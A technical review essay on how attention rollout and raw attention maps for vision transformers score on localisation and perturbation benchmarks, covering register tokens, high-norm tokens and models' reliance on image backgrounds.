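A centre baseline probably matters more for attention maps than its rare use suggests. A map that always highlights the centre, as those from DINOv2's last-layer heads tend to, would score well on centred objects even if the objects had no effect on it. The main comparisons by Chefer and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from the objects' positions.

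### What a 14 by 14 grid allows

The coarse patch grid limits the score of even a perfect map. Suppose a square object is 48 pixels wide, or three patches, and sits half a patch off the grid in both directions. It fully covers 4 patches, half of 8 more, and a quarter of 4 at the corners. The highest IoU comes from marking the 12 patches that are at least half covered. Their intersection with the object has an area of 8 patches and their union has an area of 13, so the IoU can't exceed 0.62. For a square 144 pixels wide with the same offset, the limit is 0.82.

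Enlarging the map smoothly can recover part of the loss if patches half covered by the object get intermediate scores, but a patch's attention score need not reflect how much of it the object covers. All maps built from the same attention matrices share this limit, so it matters little when comparing rollout with raw attention. It matters more when comparing them with methods that score single pixels, or when comparing models with different patch sizes. Choe and colleagues treat the resolution of the heat map, 14 by 14 or 28 by 28, as one of the settings to tune for each method.

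### Removing the highest or the lowest scores first

Perturbation tests measure faithfulness by hiding parts of the image in the order of the map's scores and recording how the model's output changes. They don't use outlines. Papers often report their results next to the localisation scores.

Chefer and colleagues hide pixels from the highest score to the lowest in what they call the positive test, and from the lowest to the highest in the negative test. If $\mathrm{Acc}(q)$ is the model's accuracy after hiding a fraction $q$ of the pixels, the result is the area under the curve between 10% and 90%:

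$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_{0.1}^{0.9}\mathrm{Acc}(q)\,dq .$$

With a good map, the positive test hides the important pixels early, so a smaller area under the curve is better, while in the negative test a larger area is better. Niu and colleagues instead measure the change in the model's confidence, so a larger area is better in the positive test and a smaller one in the negative test. Izadi and colleagues pair deletion with insertion, which starts from a blurred image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first.

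Much of the curve has little to do with the object. If the object covers a quarter of the image and the map ranks its pixels perfectly, the object is gone once 25% of the pixels are removed. The rest of the curve, four fifths of the range from 10% to 90%, depends on the order in which the background is removed.

Izadi and colleagues note that deletion can also underestimate a patch's importance when other patches carry the same evidence, because hiding that one patch may barely change the output. Insertion has the opposite problem, since a patch revealed on its own lacks the surroundings that gave it meaning.

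### Masked images are unlike the training data

The most serious objection is that a photograph with grey or black holes looks unlike any training image, so the model may fail because the image is strange rather than because the hidden pixels mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

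Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), hides the pixels that a map ranks highest in every training and test image, retrains the network from scratch, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are hidden. They tested this on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, using the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed.

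Retraining has its own problems. The retrained network is different from the one whose prediction the map was meant to explain, and it may learn to use cues that the original ignored. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists later studies that found pitfalls in filling the holes with a fixed value. One possible reason is that an object-shaped hole still reveals the object, so a network can learn from the hole's shape. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each level of damage. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers retraining one of the more defensible tests, but notes that the computation required has kept it to small experiments.

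Tests that need less computation try to limit how much the altered images distort the result. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) hides at most 15% of the pixels, whereas nearly all of the range that Chefer and colleagues use is above 15%. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) counts only a change in the prediction towards one specific, plausible class, because a strange image can push the prediction towards any class.

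Without such precautions, the ranking of methods may depend on the test's details. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) used 10,000 small images and removed the highest-scoring pixels first. One method ranked best when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and another when they were filled with random colours. In the negative test, which removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking was the same for both fillings, which is some reason to trust that test more. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) found deletion mostly uninformative on another convolutional network, because most methods did no better than a random mask. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), which tests transformers, also reports that existing scores depend on the order of removal and fail to identify a random map as worthless.

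Vision transformers allow a better test, because they can process an image with some of its patch tokens missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared dropping tokens from a small vision transformer with blacking out pixels for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 shifted towards answers such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", whichever patches were chosen. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one. Training it with half of the patches missing hardly changed this, so retraining seems unnecessary for that model.

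They also checked whether the test can recognise a good explanation. For ResNet-50, the network's own explanations, those of other networks and random ones all changed its predictions at about the same rate. When tokens were dropped from the transformer, its own explanations changed its predictions fastest and random ones had little effect. Dropping tokens also suits attention maps, which have only one score per patch. However, Chefer and colleagues and Niu and colleagues hide pixels instead, and the ResNet-50 figures don't show how much this distorts the results for a vision transformer.

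## How do combined attention maps score?

Rollout usually scores better than the last layer's attention alone. Chefer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* together supply 15 comparisons of the two on images, and rollout was ahead in 14 of them. To see how much that is worth, one can ask how far ahead a class-specific method gets on the same test, and what share of that gap rollout closes:

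$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{rollout}-\text{raw attention}}{\text{class-specific method}-\text{raw attention}}.$$

A share of 100% means that rollout draws level with the class-specific method, which may itself be far from perfect.

### The 2021 scores

Chefer and colleagues tested ViT-Base and took raw attention from its last layer. The class-specific method in the next two tables is their own, which combines attention with gradients and with relevance scores traced back from the class. The first three rows use ImageNet-Segmentation, and the last two use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. All scores are percentages.

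| Test | Raw attention | Rollout | Class-specific method | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel accuracy | 67.84 | 73.54 | 79.70 | 48% |
| Mean IoU | 46.37 | 55.42 | 61.95 | 58% |
| Average precision | 80.24 | 84.76 | 86.03 | 78% |
| Lowest scores hidden first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 54.16 | 88% |
| Highest scores hidden first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.03 | 57% |

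Rollout closes between half and nine tenths of the gap, depending on the test. It does better on average precision than on pixel accuracy or mean IoU, which both threshold each map at its mean. Some of rollout's remaining deficit therefore probably comes from where the mean falls among its scores, and a better threshold might remove it.

The perturbation rows give scores for explanations of the class the model predicted. When Chefer and colleagues used the true class instead, their method's scores improved to 55.04 and 16.04. Rollout's map is the same for both classes, so its scores stay the same and the shares fall from 88% to 80% and from 57% to 50%.

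Another baseline in the same study, partial LRP, traces relevance from the output back only as far as the last layer's attention. It reached a mean IoU of 57.94 and a pixel accuracy of 76.31, both higher than rollout's, and nearly the same average precision (84.67). It did slightly better than rollout when the highest scores were hidden first (19.64), but worse when the lowest were (50.49). One layer with better weighting can thus do about as well as all 12 weighted equally, so rollout's lead over raw attention doesn't show that a good map needs the earlier layers.

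At least some of these figures are reproducible. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) reran the segmentation test and got the same mean IoU and average precision for raw attention, with a pixel accuracy of 67.87 instead of 67.84. Its results for the class-specific method also matched almost exactly. This is good evidence that the calculations were right, but not that other images or models would give similar results.

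The ranking of the methods is less settled for images deliberately altered to mislead the model. Hu and colleagues (2024), whose paper the reproduction study checked, ranked rollout fourth of five methods, just above raw attention. In the reproduction on ViT, rollout came second, behind the class-specific method, and raw attention was again last.

### The 2023 scores

Niu and colleagues also used ViT-Base and included the 2021 class-specific method among their baselines. They tested on ImageNet and on LRN, their own collection of 34,488 road scenes for hazard warnings.

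| Dataset and test | Raw attention | Rollout | Class-specific method | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, pointing game | 59.21 | 70.33 | 75.50 | 68% |
| ImageNet, box IoU | 46.37 | 52.91 | 53.41 | 93% |
| ImageNet, highest scores hidden first (higher is better) | 45.57 | 53.31 | 53.47 | 98% |
| ImageNet, lowest scores hidden first (lower is better) | 24.36 | 21.01 | 16.91 | 45% |
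| LRN, pointing game | 33.56 | 41.78 | 50.22 | 49% |
| LRN, box IoU | 24.11 | 32.55 | 45.56 | 39% |
| LRN, highest scores hidden first (higher is better) | 33.16 | 37.92 | 44.39 | 42% |
| LRN, lowest scores hidden first (lower is better) | 31.30 | 35.42 | 20.38 | rollout is worse |

(The perturbation scores are changes in confidence, so they run in the opposite direction from those of 2021.)

On ImageNet, rollout's brightest pixel fell inside the object's box in 70% of images, compared with 59% for raw attention. On LRN, it missed the object in more than half of images. Rollout lost only one of the 15 comparisons, the one in the last row. There, hiding the pixels that rollout ranked lowest changed the model's confidence more than hiding those that raw attention ranked lowest, so rollout was worse at identifying pixels that don't matter.

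Road scenes are probably harder for any class-agnostic map, since they often contain several vehicles and people but the warning concerns only one of them. Each LRN label also combines a type of road user with a direction, such as "watch out for the pedestrian ahead right", so the same pedestrian would belong to a different class on the other side of the road. A model may need the surroundings to work out the direction, but the localisation tests count everything outside the road user's box as background. The scores don't distinguish the effect of using the surroundings from the effect of a crowded scene.

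The class-specific method's pointing game score also dropped on LRN, from 75.50 to 50.22. Niu and colleagues' own method scored 73.00, and rollout closes only 21% of the gap to that score. But they created both the method and the dataset, so an independent test on other road scenes would be more convincing.

### Overlaps between the two sets of scores

The 2023 results may not independently confirm those of 2021, because some of the numbers are surprisingly close. Raw attention has a score of exactly 46.37 in both papers, although Chefer and colleagues report a mean IoU over foreground and background masks, and Niu and colleagues report an IoU of boxes on a different set of images.

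Several perturbation scores also nearly match, but under the opposite test:

| Map | 2021, lowest hidden first | 2023, highest hidden first | 2021, highest hidden first | 2023, lowest hidden first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 45.57 | 23.99 | 24.36 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 53.31 | 20.05 | 21.01 |
| Class-specific method | 54.16 | 53.47 | 17.03 | 16.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 52.23 | 34.06 | 26.42 |

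For the first three maps, all six pairs of scores agree to within one point, even though one paper measures accuracy and the other measures changes in confidence. The scores for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method originally designed for convolutional networks, differ by 8 to 11 points. It is unclear from the scores alone why the other pairs are so close, so the two papers may not confirm each other independently, and it seems safer to count the ImageNet perturbation results only once.

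### A generative model

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried rollout on MAGMA, a model with 6 billion parameters that writes text about an image. MAGMA has no [CLS] token, so they added the label to the prompt and combined the attention from the label's position. Their own method, AtMan, weakens the attention paid to one patch and to similar patches, then measures how much less likely the correct label becomes.

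On 27,871 images from OpenImages, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan and 58.3 for the 2021 class-specific method. Most of rollout's weight collected in large artefacts at the last two image patches. Removing the last patch raised the score, but the map no longer covered that part of the image.

These scores measure something different from the average precision in the 2021 table, because Deiseroth and colleagues define precision as the share of a map's total score that lies on the object. The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a uniform map, with the same score everywhere, would get about 56. Rollout therefore did worse than a uniform map, the older class-specific method did barely better, and AtMan did better by less than 10 points.

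They suggest that the artefacts may come from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last image patches can therefore draw on the whole image. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because repeated mixing under a causal mask should favour the *first* tokens, as in the language models that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied. The failure is also weak evidence about ordinary vision transformers, which have no such mask. And since the experiment didn't include raw attention, we can't tell whether combining the layers caused the problem or the last layer already had it.

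### Industrial inspection

The 2026 audit used two datasets, and rollout did much better on one than on the other. The first contains maps of semiconductor wafers, which show the chips that failed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, from scratch to recognise nine patterns, using three random seeds. It then set pixels to zero in the order of each map's scores and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower result is better:

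| Map for ViT-Tiny | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

RISE treats the model as a black box. It covers the image with 4,000 random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the model stays confident when that pixel is visible. With RISE as the comparison instead of the class-specific method, combining layers closed 57% of the gap on wafer maps and 43% on photographs. The 57% is approximate because the RISE scores come from a single seed. A random order of pixels scored 0.480 on the wafer maps, so rollout's advantage over chance was more than twice that of last-layer attention.

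Rollout's good score on wafer maps depends heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels. Zero is a reasonable choice because it is also the value for the area outside the wafer. When the audit blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693 on the one seed it tested. Rollout on ViT-Tiny fell from first to third among four pairs of model and method, the other three of which used Grad-CAM on other networks. The paper suggests that a blurred cluster of failed chips may still be visible enough for the model to recognise. That seems plausible, and if so, blurring would penalise a map for marking a small defect precisely.

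The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products and materials, some with defects that annotators have outlined. The audit used pretrained models and tested 200 defective examples with one seed. Rollout on ViT-Tiny now had the worst deletion score of the four pairs but the highest overlap with the outlined defects (IoU 0.244). The Grad-CAM maps of the other networks reached 0.102 to 0.141, and RISE on the same ViT-Tiny reached 0.116.

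An IoU of 0.244 is better than it looks because the test limits how high the score can be for small defects. The test marks the brighter half of every map as defect, so if a defect covers 5% of the image, the IoU can't exceed 0.10, even if the defect lies entirely inside the marked half.

On the photographs, localisation and faithfulness give opposite rankings. The paper interprets this as showing that ViT-Tiny's attention covers the defect but does not rank the pixels by how much the decision depends on them. It also notes that ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four models, with a balanced accuracy of 87% against 92–94% for the others, which makes comparisons between the models harder to interpret.

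### Medical images and other training methods

Most of the recent medical comparisons test gradient-weighted versions of rollout, which add information about the class. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared one of these versions with Grad-CAM on four models, including ViT, DeiT and DINO, using images of eight types of blood cells and ultrasound scans of the breast. Grad-CAM did better in both deletion and insertion tests, and its maps were more focused. DINO with Grad-CAM had the best scores on both datasets.

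How a model was trained therefore affects the quality of its maps, as it did for single-layer attention. But Barekatain and Glocker didn't compare plain rollout with raw attention, so their results don't measure the benefit of combining layers. The results do suggest that adding gradients to rollout isn't enough to beat a simpler class-specific method.

*Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compares plain rollout, gradient-weighted rollout and a gradient-weighted map of the last layer alone. All three highlighted a widened pancreatic duct, an important secondary sign of pancreatic cancer. Plain rollout was the noisiest and most diffuse, while the last-layer map, which does not combine layers, was the most focused. However, this is a visual comparison of example images, and a focused map can still highlight the wrong place.

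Similarly, the earlier *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) found that a gradient-based method outperformed an attention-based and a model-agnostic one on chest X-rays. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps with other common methods on images of colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone fractures and implants. It found that the usefulness of attention maps depended on the context, and that they didn't consistently provide the insight that medical decisions require.

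These studies are hard to combine partly because Grad-CAM's position relative to rollout changes so much. In the 2021 comparison, its mean IoU was 40.82, well below rollout's 55.42. In 2023, it was slightly ahead of rollout in the pointing game on ImageNet and about 10 points ahead on LRN. On the wafer maps, Grad-CAM applied to ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, no better than a random order of pixels. But on blood cells and ultrasound, Grad-CAM beat gradient-weighted rollout.

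Part of this may be due to implementation. Grad-CAM needs a layer with a separate vector for each location in the image. ViT-Base's classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the gradients for the final patch vectors are all zero, and Chefer and colleagues had to use the last attention layer instead. Other researchers may choose a different layer and get quite different maps that are also called Grad-CAM.

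A benchmark from August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, removes some of the other differences between studies. It applies 13 explanation methods to 8 vision transformers and convolutional networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images, map rescaling and five measures throughout. Every map explains the class the model predicted. With 1,000 images, a success rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. Such a test could easily detect a gain as large as rollout's 11 points in the pointing game, but not a half-point difference between two good methods.

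## Could the highlighted background be what the model uses?

The localisation scores above count every bright background patch as a mistake. Suppose a vision transformer correctly labels a photograph "ship", and the combined map is brightest on a patch of open water. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Method error: the patch had little effect on the prediction and the map exaggerates it, for example because rollout leaves out the value vectors.
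- Storage: the model has overwritten the patch's vector with information about the whole picture, and [CLS] reads that information there. The token matters, but the water in it doesn't.
- Scenery: the water itself is evidence, because ships in the training images were usually at sea.

The heat map looks the same whether the background is highlighted because of an error in the method, because the model stores information there, or because the model uses the scenery. Only an error in the method calls for a better way of combining the weights. If the model stores information in the background, one has to find out where that information came from. If it uses the scenery, the map is right and the human-drawn outline is the wrong standard.

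### Patches that store information

The evidence for storage starts with DINOv2. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in its largest version had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These are called high-norm tokens, because a vector's norm is its length. They mostly appeared in uniform areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information. They stood out from around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them, and the original DINO had none.

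To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single token vectors:

| Test (accuracy in % unless noted) | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
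| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained more about the whole image. Their advantage over other tokens in classification accuracy was only 3 points on ImageNet, but over 60 points for aircraft, cars and birds. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and retrieve global information.

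A linear model can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) intervened in the network itself. In a ViT-Base version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, the high norms appeared after the feed-forward sublayer of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. Copying the highest activation of such neurons to another patch, and setting the neurons to zero everywhere else, moved both the high norm and the attention of [CLS] to that patch. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs a high-norm token, although its location hardly matters.

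In about 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word written on them, they also moved high norms onto the patches containing the word. The word misled CLIP in 50.5% of cases before the change and 7.5% after it, about the same as when they covered the text with its average colour (7.6%). The model seems not to use a high-norm patch's own content, so if a heat map highlights such a patch, the pixels underneath probably had little effect on the prediction.

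However, a high norm doesn't prove that a token stores information. An attention head must distribute its attention even when no token is useful to it, and a high-norm token may only be absorbing that attention. Jiang and colleagues note that a bias added to the attention can serve the same role as these tokens, which suggests that part of that role is the same for every image. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in image generators with extra tokens, the tokens with the highest norms were the worst at predicting the class, with about 2% accuracy, while some others reached about 90%. If a bright patch only absorbs spare attention, highlighting it is a method error, because its large weight contributes nothing specific to the image.

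*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, March 2026) replicated the main findings for the largest DINOv2 and also found high-norm tokens in several models with fewer than 300 million parameters. In two of these smaller models, high-norm tokens predicted the ImageNet class about 10 points better than ordinary ones. But in PVT, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, they were worse at predicting it (63.5% against 69.3%). DINOv2-Large had attention peaks on tokens with ordinary norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of the high norms an open question.

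ViT-Base models trained on labels may not rely much on storage before the last layer. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that the model's patch tokens keep information about their own location until the last layer. They also cut [CLS] off from the patches in layers 1 to 11 and inserted a constant [CLS] vector at layer 12. The network still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. Most of what [CLS] needs can therefore reach it in the last layer, which supports using raw attention for this model. However, the patches could still exchange information with each other in the earlier layers.

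Rollout should, in principle, handle storage better than raw attention. Suppose [CLS] reads from a water patch that gathered information about the ship in layers 1 to 6. Raw attention attributes everything to the water. Rollout continues the random walk through those six layers, and the residual connections alone keep it on the patch with a probability of only 1/64. The rest of the weight follows the patch's attention, which may lead to the ship. But if the patch mostly attends to other water patches in the early layers, the walk stays on the water. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward sublayer that creates the high norm.

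### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to give the model other places to store information. They add a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discard them after the last layer. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model they trained this way. A single register was enough to remove the visible peaks from DINOv2's attention maps, though the main experiments used four. ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2).

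Registers of this kind require training the model again. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding an empty token to a finished model and moving the high norms there. They then measured how well the last layer's [CLS] attention marks the object on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 80.6 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 91.4 | 79.0 | 33.9 |
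| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 87.6 | 81.1 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 76.0 | 79.2 | 34.7 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 74.2 | 82.1 | 40.0 |

Adding a register afterwards helped OpenCLIP and made little difference to DINOv2. Trained registers give much cleaner maps to look at, but two of the three scores went down. (The mean IoU here can't be the average of foreground and background IoU at the same threshold as the pixel accuracy. With a pixel accuracy of 87.6%, that average can't be below 43.8%. So these values aren't comparable with the mean IoU from 2021.)

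Registers help more with LOST, a method that finds objects from the similarity of patch vectors. In experiments by Darcet and colleagues, adding registers raised LOST's success rate on one set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but lowered it slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that high norms are only a symptom. They score each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and that of [CLS], which is different from attention. They then check whether the highest-scoring patch lies in the object's box. It did in 42.7% of ImageNet images for a vision transformer trained on labels and 41.5% for one with registers. For OpenCLIP, registers lowered the rate from 39.8% to 37.6%. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3%, while the convolutional ResNet reached 68.4%. If the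 boxes cover 40% of the image on average, the transformers do about as well as picking a patch at random.

Registers can also make a map less complete, because [CLS] no longer has to draw its information directly from the patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that this may make it harder to locate the evidence behind the global representation. Suppose, for illustration, that [CLS] gives 60% of its attention to registers. Registers have no position in the image, so a heat map omits them and rescales the remaining 40% as if it were all of the attention. The map may look cleaner because it leaves out the information stored in the registers.

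### Why might image labels favour the background?

Shi and colleagues describe what they call lazy aggregation, in which the model spreads information about the object into the background and uses those background patches to represent the image. They suggest that this happens because the labels used in training don't specify where the object is, background patches are numerous, and attention lets any patch take in information about the object.

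Their best evidence for this comes from hiding the patches with the highest similarity to [CLS] in the input image and running the model again. Accuracy didn't fall even with up to 70% of the patches hidden, and sometimes rose slightly. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches instead lowered accuracy by up to 60%. The pixels of the high-scoring patches were therefore mostly unnecessary, which fits the idea that the model stores information in these patches much better than the idea that it uses the background they show. But the test doesn't show that the model needs the stored information, since the model could store it in other patches once these are hidden.

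Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of ViT-Small raised the share of images with the top patch in the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The higher share supports the idea that long-range attention contributes to the problem. Shi and colleagues' proposed remedy changes training so that the image's representation averages only selected, stable patch features. It raised the share for DINO from 44.5% to 69.7%.

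In September 2026, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, tried to derive the preference for background mathematically. They simplify the network to a single attention layer without a softmax, followed by an average over all tokens. Let $x_j$ be the patch vectors, $\bar x$ their mean, $\theta$ the classifier and $e$ the prediction error. The gradient for the matrix $W$ that determines the attention is

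$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=e\,\bar x\left(\sum_{f\in\text{object}}(\theta^\top x_f)\,x_f^\top+\sum_{b\in\text{background}}(\theta^\top x_b)\,x_b^\top\right).$$

They assume that background patches look nearly the same in every image, while object patches vary a lot. The second sum then points in nearly the same direction at every training step, while the first fluctuates. They conclude that after $t$ steps, attention to the background has grown in proportion to $t$, but attention to the object only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The model would learn to rely on the background before it has learned much about the object.

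The idea is plausible, but the derivation doesn't prove it. Growth like $\sqrt t$ requires the fluctuating steps to average zero, and the derivation's object term generally has a nonzero average. If each step has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, then after 10,000 steps the average part adds up to 1,000 and the random part to only about 100. The factor $e\,\bar x$ also varies between images and multiplies both sums, so the background updates aren't as consistent as the argument requires. The model in the derivation has only one layer, so it can't store information by writing it into a patch and reading it again later. The assumption of a constant background also fits ultrasound scans better than holiday photographs.

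Bai and colleagues measured the effect on three sets of medical images, again scoring patches by their similarity to [CLS]. Averaged over the three sets, a ViT-Base classifier was nearly as accurate as ResNet-50 (83.6% against 87.1%), but its highest-scoring patch fell in the lesion's box in only 16.8% of images, compared with 68.5% for ResNet-50. On breast ultrasound, where lesions cover 5.8% of the image, the transformer's rate was 7.1%. Its top patch on those images is therefore close to random, rather than reliably on an informative part of the background.

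### When the scenery is evidence

If a model stores information in a background patch, that patch can matter even when its pixels don't. To test whether the pixels matter too, researchers hide or damage either the object or its surroundings.

Ghiasi and colleagues took ImageNet training images with bounding boxes and masked everything outside the box or everything inside it. They then checked whether the right class was among the model's top five answers:

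| Model | Only the background visible | Only the box visible | Full image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.59 | 95.64 | 99.22 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33.69 | 96.18 | 99.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.69 | 89.69 | 98.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.68 | 90.74 | 98.85 |

The values are normalised accuracies in percent. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, so the background alone contains a lot of information that the transformers can use. They were better than the convolutional networks at classifying images from the background alone, but also lost less accuracy when the background was missing. ViT-B/16 may not use the background when the object is visible, so the 32% doesn't mean that it relies on the background in a third of images. Removing the background lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points. The drop would probably be larger if the boxes didn't include some background,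 as Ghiasi and colleagues point out. The shape of the mask can also be a clue, as in the retraining tests.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used outlines instead of boxes. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in 10 classes such as bird, ship and truck. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and ten times each, for about 5,000 test images. This makes 350,000 trials per model. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

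$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the result lies between −1 and 1. For example, a model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative value means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

The models were more sensitive to the object on average, but this varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the object. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. DeiT had a much lower RFS than ViT, possibly because it was trained with heavier image alterations. Training on image–caption pairs also tended to lower RFS. A larger region receives more noise in total, but the results were similar when Moayeri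 and colleagues corrected for this.

Medical images may be more prone to this problem. Bai and colleagues gave their breast ultrasound classifier only the lesion or only the background, and measured how clearly the [CLS] vectors separated into the three classes (normal, benign and malignant). On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, whole images scored 0.751, backgrounds 0.631 and lesions 0.250. They interpreted this as the model relying on background shortcuts. But a normal scan has no lesion to remove, so a hole could reveal that the scan had a lesion, and its outline might help distinguish benign from malignant. Filling the hole with realistic tissue would be a better test.

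### Could a perfect outline be a bad explanation?

These experiments support a simple argument against judging explanation maps by how well they outline the object:

1. A good explanation of a prediction shows what the model used to make it.
2. Models sometimes use the background.
3. When they do, a map that covers exactly the object leaves out something the model used.

So a map with perfect localisation can be unfaithful. The first premise is partly a matter of definition. It suits someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake, but not someone who wants to use the map to find objects. The second premise seems well supported, at least for some classes. The third follows from the first two, although the omission may be minor if the background had little influence.

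But the argument doesn't show that a particular map is correct when it highlights the background. A model may use the water around a ship while rollout highlights an irrelevant cloud. We need separate evidence that rollout's map tracks what the model uses.

Measurements also show that better localisation of the object doesn't always go with greater reliance on it. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with objects about equally well across models whose RFS differed widely. When Shi and colleagues enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, the top-scoring patch fell on the object more often (52% instead of 44%). But when Moayeri and colleagues compared vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, the one with larger patches was relatively *less* sensitive to the object. The two studies used different models and different kinds of map, so their results don't directly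 contradict each other, but they are a reason not to read better localisation as greater reliance on the object.

People who score maps against the object's outline usually argue that maps need to be readable and that most benchmark images have one decisive object. A map that scatters weight over the image may be faithful to the model but useless to a reader. The argument has some support, since ViT-B/16 kept over 95% of its top-five accuracy when only the object's box was visible. For images like these, the outline is a reasonable stand-in for what the model needs, and a map that mostly highlights background such as grass is probably wrong.

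Localisation can be a useful average score but fail on exactly the images for which people most want an explanation, such as one where a model recognises a ship by the water around it. One could reduce this problem by computing localisation scores only on images where the prediction stays the same when the background is removed but changes when the object is removed. If a background patch is highlighted in such an image, it is much harder to argue that the model relies on the scenery there, although it could still be using the patch to store information.

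### Is attention an explanation at all?

In 2019, language researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out words. Jain and Wallace could also find very different attention weights for the same text that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two conflicting heat maps fit the same prediction, one can't treat either as *the* reason for it.

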